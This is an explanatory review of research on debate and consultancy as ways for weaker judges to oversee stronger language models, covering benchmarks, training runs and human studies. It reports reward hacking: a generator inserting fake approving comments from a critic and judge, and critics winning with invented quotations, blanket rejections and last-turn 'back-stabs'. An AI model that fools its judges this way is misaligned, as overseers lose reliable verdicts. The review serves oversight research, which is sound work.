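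This is encouraging for debate, because a developer can measure who wins without knowing who is right. But the debaters in the tournament differed in more than persuasiveness. The choice of model affected a debater's rating most, and stronger debaters used more verified quotations. The ratings therefore partly measure skill at finding evidence in a story, which helps the debater whose answer has more evidence behind it.

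The ratings also came from model judges. In a smaller test with people, two weaker debaters produced lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo had, as expected. But the results for these two were very similar despite their widely different ratings of 79 and −60. A rise in a model judge's ratings may therefore not be a good guide to what will convince a person.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, to test judges who lack ability as well as judges who lack information. Three tasks had a text that only the advocates could read. Five had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, logic, difficult science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth combined images with text. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judges, one of which was another copy of the same model.

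Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy throughout. The harder test was whether it did better than letting the judge answer alone. When there was a hidden text, it did for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but no judge did as well as when it could simply read the text. On the five tasks without one, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
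|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The two middle rows are probably the most relevant to supervising a stronger model, since of the other judges, Gemma could hardly follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging its equal. Those two rows show a small benefit at most. Khan and colleagues found something similar in earlier trials. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, it did worse than with ordinary prompting on all but one. GPT-4 debaters did not help the weaker Claude 2 either.

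Some failed debates suggest why. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic that their strongest judge had misjudged. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, which didn't help because the judge failed to recognise the refutation. In 6 of 12 failures on questions about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had found an interpretation that supported it.

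The advantage of the right answer was also less impressive here. All the debaters were more persuasive when defending right answers, but on tasks with no hidden text this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. Selecting the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. (The ratings themselves are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Kenton and colleagues divided by 500 instead of 400, so that a 100-point advantage means a 61% chance of winning.)

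### Letting the advocate choose its answer

A real assistant would normally defend its own answer, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. These answers were right on 88% of questions in the tasks with a hidden text, 84% in the text-only tasks without one, and 71% in the task with images.

Judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. This can be hard to see from their accuracy. If p is the share of answers that are right,

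judge's accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Suppose the judge believes the consultant 90% of the time in either case, so t and f are both 0.9. With p at 0.84, the judge is right on 77% of questions, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are wrong. If they served as the reward in training, wrong answers would receive the same reward on average as right ones, and training could entrench mistakes the model already made.

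When an opponent defended the other answer, judges became much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone, because believing a consultant that is right 88% of the time usually leads to the right answer. But for training, it matters more that judges can tell when the stronger model is wrong, and the opponent helped them do that.

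Assigning consultants the wrong answer 50% of the time therefore exaggerates how often they would mislead a judge in practice, but it doesn't cause judges' difficulty in spotting wrong answers. Judges were worse at spotting wrong answers that the consultant had chosen than wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions on which consultants chose wrong answers were harder. Models may also argue more effectively for wrong answers they believe.

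### Where the advantage comes from

Much of the right side's advantage in the story debates depended on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues found that the model judge was less accurate when it saw only the arguments than when it also saw the quotations, and most accurate when it saw only the quotations, so the advocates' own words helped the wrong side. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% also said that quotations mostly decided their verdicts.

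Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that checking quotations contributed more than argument did, and they doubt that people supervising a far more capable system would have such a tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

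The models' earlier training also favoured the truth, though this advantage may not last. Developers had trained them to be honest, and models that had to defend a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question often conceded or admitted the error in their own argument. Khan and colleagues could not stop this by changing the prompts, which is one reason they preferred stories, where a long text contains quotes that either side can use. They point out that a judge would be 100% accurate if the wrong side always gave up. That would be useless in practice, because a model that doesn't know which answer is wrong can't be relied on to give up at the right time.

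The same reluctance ended a New York University project in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the team dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Experiments with such models can understate how persuasive a model willing to deceive would be, a limitation that both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues mention.

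A model that has to defend a wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate lying from defending a wrong answer by using moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no reference answers. They asked four models 300 questions several times each, reworded the questions, and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

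All four models won more often when arguing for their stated beliefs. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model side by side, it generally rated those written against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest, by analogy with people, that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments.

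The judge's prior opinions could explain both results. When debates on a question were repeated, the judge usually chose the same side whichever debaters were arguing, with average agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the format. Carro and colleagues conclude that these opinions played a large part. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tends to share the debaters' moral views, they will win more often when they argue for those views, even with worse arguments. So the study is weak evidence that sincerity makes a model persuasive, but better evidence that insincere arguments may not look worse to a reader.

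### When both answers can be wrong

In most of these debates, one side is always right, which a judge supervising new work can't assume. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, let models write their own solutions to programming tasks and grid puzzles, so both debaters could be right or both could be wrong, and the judge could say so. GPT-5-mini debated with the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge.

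Verdicts were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only one. On the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge's false positive rate was 30% when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each model also argued separately for its own, and 90% when the models debated. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after separate arguments and 11% after a debate.

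Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that at least one of them must be right. That was always true in the story debates, so the assumption did no harm. Here the assumption led the judge to accept wrong solutions that it would have rejected without a debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when shown the solutions alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

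The pair got a more favourable result in May, with Naman Goyal, after changing the format and using stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and a critic decided whether to agree with it. They compared this with an open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own solution unopposed. Their measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, scoring each separately, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The percentages in the table are the shares of problems that each model could solve by itself.

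| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B (67.7%) | GPT-OSS-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
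| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The changes in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. The change in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions the judge rejected hardly changed.

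Elasky and colleagues found that pairings benefited only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairings that failed, the judge checked less for itself once the critic had objected, and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

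The difference from February may be largely due to the judges. Qwen3-4B gained nothing in May either. *When does debate help a weak judge*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge and reports that the same three pairings also improved on mathematics. With only five pairings, though, the explanations are hard to tell apart. The new format is also a less demanding test of persuasion, because the critic never has to attack a solution it evaluates as correct.

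### Selecting solutions that survive a critic

All of these studies tested whether argument helps a judge reach the right verdict. A developer would use the verdicts as a reward and would care whether the resulting solutions were right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection to imitate training on that reward without actually training a model. Kenton and colleagues, who went on to train debaters, appear to cite this work in their 2026 paper as Gould and colleagues (2026).

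For each of 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate how often the highest-rated solution would be correct, and how that would change if the critic also submitted its most damaging critique.

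Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. On programming, the solutions chosen this way convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Showing the judge a critique reversed this. Adding a reply to the critique improved results further on programming and grid puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. Choosing the strongest critique instead of a typical one made no detectable difference overall, although with so few problems the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

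A stronger critique did matter on some programming problems, usually because it included an input on which the program failed. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a network with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random until it has visited every point. The task is to find the average number of moves. The proposed program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the correct answer of 20 for the sample case of two arms of length two.

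For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique worked out this case, also got 6, and left the judge with a 59% estimate that the program was right. A stronger critique got 4 and declared the formula broken, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The walker needs one move to reach an end and one to return. From the centre it then needs x more moves on average to reach the other end, where

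x = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + x)

because half the time it gets there in one move, and half the time it spends two moves going back to the end it has already visited. This gives x = 3 and a total of 5.

The program was wrong, but the refutation that convinced the judge was also mistaken. The instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it had to make mistaken objections to correct programs too. A judge that does not redo the calculation cannot tell from a mistaken objection whether the program is wrong or correct.

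## Training debaters and consultants to win

Best-of-N selection can only choose among arguments that a model already writes. When winning becomes the training reward, the model changes, and a trick that works on one question can spread to all the others. An advocate that argues alone can find the judge's errors this way, as models do in RLAIF. An opponent might expose the tricks during training. But the opponent also earns its reward from the judge, so it can find the judge's errors too, and the convincing wrong argument may then be an attack on a correct answer. That kind of mistake lowers t, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, rather than raising the false positive rate.

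### Learning to argue about the stories

An early attempt, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), trained debaters built from Claude 2. Each debater read a QuALITY story and wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other side's argument. The winner's reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that gap. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Each figure averages over weaker and stronger debaters, so the gain probably came mostly from training the judge. Judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger.

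Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, so any gain had to come from the arguments. They had fine-tuned the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from two earlier studies because the standard version accepted arguments too readily. It agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong half the time.

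Their debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against copies of itself. At each of its two turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in that side's answer at the end. They turned the rewards of two speeches into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first:

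1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the target is 67%. A method that recorded only which speech did better would treat this narrow win the same as a large one.

After training, the debater beat its earlier, imitation-only version in 82.5% of rounds. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the earlier version did. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in the same way. The judge then believed it about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

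### How much the replies contributed

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once, so Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate protocols. The table gives the judge's accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over models from different stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
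| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | The same, but each side can reply to the other's first speech | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's general tendency to accept what a consultant argues. Suppose the judge gives the right answer 90% after hearing a consultant defend it, and gives the wrong answer 70% after hearing a consultant defend that one. Both figures are above 50%, so in single consultancy the judge accepts whichever answer is defended and is right half the time. The 70% for the wrong answer leaves 30% for the right one, so the average for the right answer is (90 + 30) / 2 = 60%, and the judge picks it.

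In double consultancy, the judge can also compare the two cases directly, which helps when one answer has much better evidence in the story. Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, although neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Replies can therefore account for at most two points. The judge was also just as accurate on debates with only one speech per side and no replies.

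One debate between copies of the trained model suggests why the replies helped so little. The question is why a family is travelling together. One side says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a woman looking forward to having as many babies as she likes. The other says they want to make money, and quotes a grandfather boasting about his hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but neither settles the question. In the second turn, each side accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, which doesn't help a judge who hasn't read the story.

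The opponent seems to have mattered more for what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater was quoting almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant was quoting 70% fewer, though that figure is barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge the models had not trained against. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants had partly learned what worked on the judge used in training.

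When debaters argue about a story the judge can't see, quoting more of it makes them both more persuasive and more useful to the judge. A maths problem has no hidden text to quote, so debaters have to persuade the judge in some other way.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to debate competition maths. The same model played both the generator, which solved a problem, and the critic, which argued against the solution. In each role it could reason before writing, but the judge and the other player saw only the finished text.

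The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen. It solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The judge decided whether the generator's final answer was correct, not whether its reasoning was sound.

The judge assessed each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six favourable verdicts gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure what was happening, not to set these rewards. For comparison, they trained one generator with the same judge but no critic, and another directly on the true answers.

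To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. Write TP for the number of right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For example, a judge that accepts 40 of 50 right answers and 20 of 50 wrong ones has a coefficient of (40 × 30 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or 0.41. If wrong answers become more convincing and the judge accepts 30 of them, the coefficient falls to 0.22. If a critic instead persuades the judge to reject 10 of the 40 right answers it had accepted, the coefficient falls to 0.20. The coefficient therefore falls when either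 player misleads the judge, and Kenton and colleagues treated a fall as their sign of reward hacking.

### What the critic prevented

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the generator's reward kept rising. With one, it stayed stable for much longer. The generator's accuracy on new problems also reached a higher peak:

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
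| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic therefore closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. These figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, but include only a single run trained on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

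The two-point gain is modest, but the practical benefit is larger than the table shows. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its highest level. Without one, it peaked at 72.6% and then declined, so a developer with no true answers to check against would stop at the peak only by luck.

One late solution shows how a generator without a critic fooled the judge. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator counts the combinations of letters 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile, gets 2⁷ = 128, and assumes that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the earlier letters remain, there are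 k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704.

After that mistake, which a reader could easily miss, the solution contains obviously invented approving comments from the critic and the judge, although there was no critic, and text celebrating an "easy win". The real judge accepted the solution. About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

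Such tricks may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. This gap widened less for the generator rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, whereas the mathematics differs.

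With a critic, the impersonation did not take hold, although the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques were very good. When one problem asked for the smallest possible value of a product, the generator answered about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that no positive numbers could produce the case on which this answer relied. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the mistake was hard to spot from the answer alone.

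### The critic's own tricks

This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to trust longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so training does little to favor the right ones.

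The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, but did not limit its private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. They now think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

Even the short critiques were often dishonest. The standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm a correct solution. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward. Critics told to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

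In one problem, three logarithms have to form a geometric sequence, and the generator correctly finds x = 64 and x = 1/4. The critic calls the solution self-contradictory, claiming that it uses an equation that holds only when the first term isn't zero. But the generator had checked the zero case separately and ruled it out. The judge redoes the work and rejects the objection, but a judge that trusted confident criticism would have marked the correct answer wrong.

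Kenton and colleagues tolerate some lying by the critic. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the truth. Only the generator's first solution matters after training, so a critic that lies can still be doing its job. But they are bothered by how crude the lies were. The critic wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable. They also worry that the word limit stops it from explaining subtle errors.

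A separate experiment suggests that the critic was better at recognizing correct solutions than at convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

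### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the generator quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped more, so that accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from the reply, probably because the critic had already kept its verdicts stable.

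In the debates, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When the generator could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides. In one exchange, the critic had found no error and only urged the judge to examine a derivative carefully. The generator truthfully replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge accepted its correct answer.

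Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the generator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. In one case it worked through a method that produced no valid answer and then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as usual.

Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, which was rewarded for being wrong, this generator only had to win, and solving the problem was apparently the easier way to do that. By contrast, a critic instructed to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge kept believing them. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a normal critic. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive might not stop so easily.

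### When critics win with spurious objections

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that the critic gained an advantage over the proposer. Their debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B models working on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the debaters' model. In the shorter game, the critic responded once to the proposed solution. The longer game added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

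With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, though less accurate than those from training on the true answers. But after the first 50 steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

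The critic had learned to condemn every solution, whatever its merits, in harsh, emotive language. A typical objection was that the solution was not a complete proof. In the longer game it also learned what Wells and colleagues call a back-stab, agreeing with the solution in its first critique and then declaring it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Solutions kept improving while the judge rejected so many good ones, probably because the training method, like GRPO, scores each solution against its group's average. The proposer can therefore learn as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a right solution still earns 0.08 more on average. In the DeepMind runs without a word limit, the critic may have eliminated even this kind of difference.

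Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration rather than a firm comparison. They ran each setup once and put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues offer task difficulty as an explanation. In their view, the Qwen model had little left to learn on MATH, as a solver or as a judge, and Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. An easy task could well encourage spurious objections, because when most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has to earn most of its reward by attacking right ones. The DeepMind generator was still wrong on about a quarter of problems at its peak, so its critic had real mistakes to find. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because on those harder problems the DeepMind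 critic won almost every time until the researchers limited the length of its output.

Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which gave the critic no incentive to be honest and always let it speak last. DeepMind's main experiment shared both features, so neither can explain why the results differed. Speaking order may still matter, since DeepMind's weakened judge did better when the generator could answer the critic, but the extra information in the reply could also explain that improvement.

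The word limit has the best evidence, because the DeepMind team saw a failure much like the one Wells and colleagues describe and stopped it by shortening the critiques. A 768-token limit allows several hundred words, well above DeepMind's maximum of 150. However, the team published no measurements from its unrestricted runs, and short critiques can also be spurious.

How carefully the judge checks arguments probably matters too, as it did in the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues ran. DeepMind's standard judge checked solutions step by step, and the critic fooled it far less often than it fooled the weakened judge. Neither team has run the other's experiment with a single feature changed, so how much each cause matters is unknown.

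Model size could also be a factor. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models in a more elaborate form of debate. The models either exploited the errors of the model assessing their claims or settled into uninformative play.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, an untrained critic did no better than having none. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, optimising the critic made no detectable difference. But that experiment used best-of-N selection, which works on each question separately, so it could not have detected a trick that a generator learns on one problem and then uses on all the others, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. A critic that keeps adapting should be most useful against such tricks.

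Wells and colleagues suggest two fixes: having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, and penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. Simultaneous statements would prevent the back-stab, but they wouldn't stop a critic from condemning everything from the start. The penalty addresses that problem more directly, but the proposer would have a strong incentive to call every objection spurious. In these experiments, only the judge could decide which objections really were spurious, and the critic has learned to fool the judge.

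## How people respond to false arguments from models

The judges in these training runs were models, and a trick that fools a model may not fool a person. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, but the people who judged Khan and colleagues' story debates usually chose correctly. Debate relies on people resisting false arguments better than true ones, and that seems to depend on whether anyone argues the other side.

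### One advocate or two

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people in which Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates. They chose ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten questions about each. Every question had one true and one false answer. Each participant picked an answer, then either read a three-round debate or questioned a single consultant before answering again.

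| | Single consultant (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

About the same share of people moved from a wrong answer to the right one after questioning a consultant as after reading a debate. But of the people who started with the right answer, 18 of 41 gave it up after questioning a consultant, compared with 4 of 38 after reading a debate. The opponent in the debate seems to have helped mainly by defending answers that people already had right.

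People who heard only a consultant abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones, so they showed no sign of resisting false arguments better than true ones. They also became much more confident without becoming more accurate. The published table combines results for consultants who argued for right answers with results for those who argued for wrong ones, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

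The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

The false answer was also hard to defend in some of these debates. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then lost interest. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with a broader belief about the topic, so the false side had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could refute this just by mentioning Concorde. Few errors in difficult technical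 work are that easy to refute. Although some false positions were this weak, people who started with the false broader belief about their topic were right only 44% of the time after a debate, up from 20%.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate than after a consultancy. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, but among verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 74% were right. When some of these people then discussed the debate in small groups, their confidence rose by another five points, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining separate verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the accuracy after the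 debate to 65.3%.

### Models that already knew the answer

Model judges had less to gain because they usually knew the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before reading anything. Its accuracy fell to 79% after a debate and 77% after a consultancy, though only the second drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, about chance level. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

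Model judges also worked in panels of three or seven. Prompts gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one, and one side outnumbered the other by one judge. The judges read a debate, answered, discussed it and answered again. The table shows how often judges whose answer was in the minority changed it during the discussion.

| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
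|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right switched positions more often than judges who were wrong. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, but they also suggest that the prompts may have fixed the false belief more firmly than the true one. The difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22). Judges in the mixed panels differed in demographic persona as well as in model.

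The finding is tentative, and it concerns copies of Claude Sonnet 4 following instructions about what to believe. By contrast, far more people moved towards the right answer than away from it after debates.

### Checking an answer the model has already given

A person checking a model's work usually sees the model's answer first and knows that most of its answers are correct. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and GPT-4 gave an answer with an explanation. GPT-4 was correct 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

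Participants estimated each option's likelihood before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they resisted false explanations a little better, but not enough to improve their accuracy. Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% with them, about what they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, though with so few people this may be luck.

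The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes participants' own explanations. Many searched for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as evidence that it was right. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

That inference is partly reasonable. Suppose someone gives GPT-4's answer a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 30% of its errors without ever casting doubt on a right answer. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

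0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%

So it can be reasonable to become more confident after a search that finds no error. But the search would also expose some of the wrong answers, and confidence in those should drop to zero. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57% (0.7 × 81%). In the experiment it rose, so participants must have found misleading material or given too much weight to whatever agreed with GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues favour the second explanation and call it confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and prefer information that fits what one already believes.

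For the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The second group of participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people could question the model. Each of 192 participants answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. When the researchers had asked the model those questions directly beforehand, it had got exactly one of the four wrong. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate, and scored 73%.

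The arguments for both sides helped people specifically when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that model judges became better at rejecting a consultant's wrong choice once an opponent argued for the other answer. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, however, people did not reject significantly more right answers as a result.

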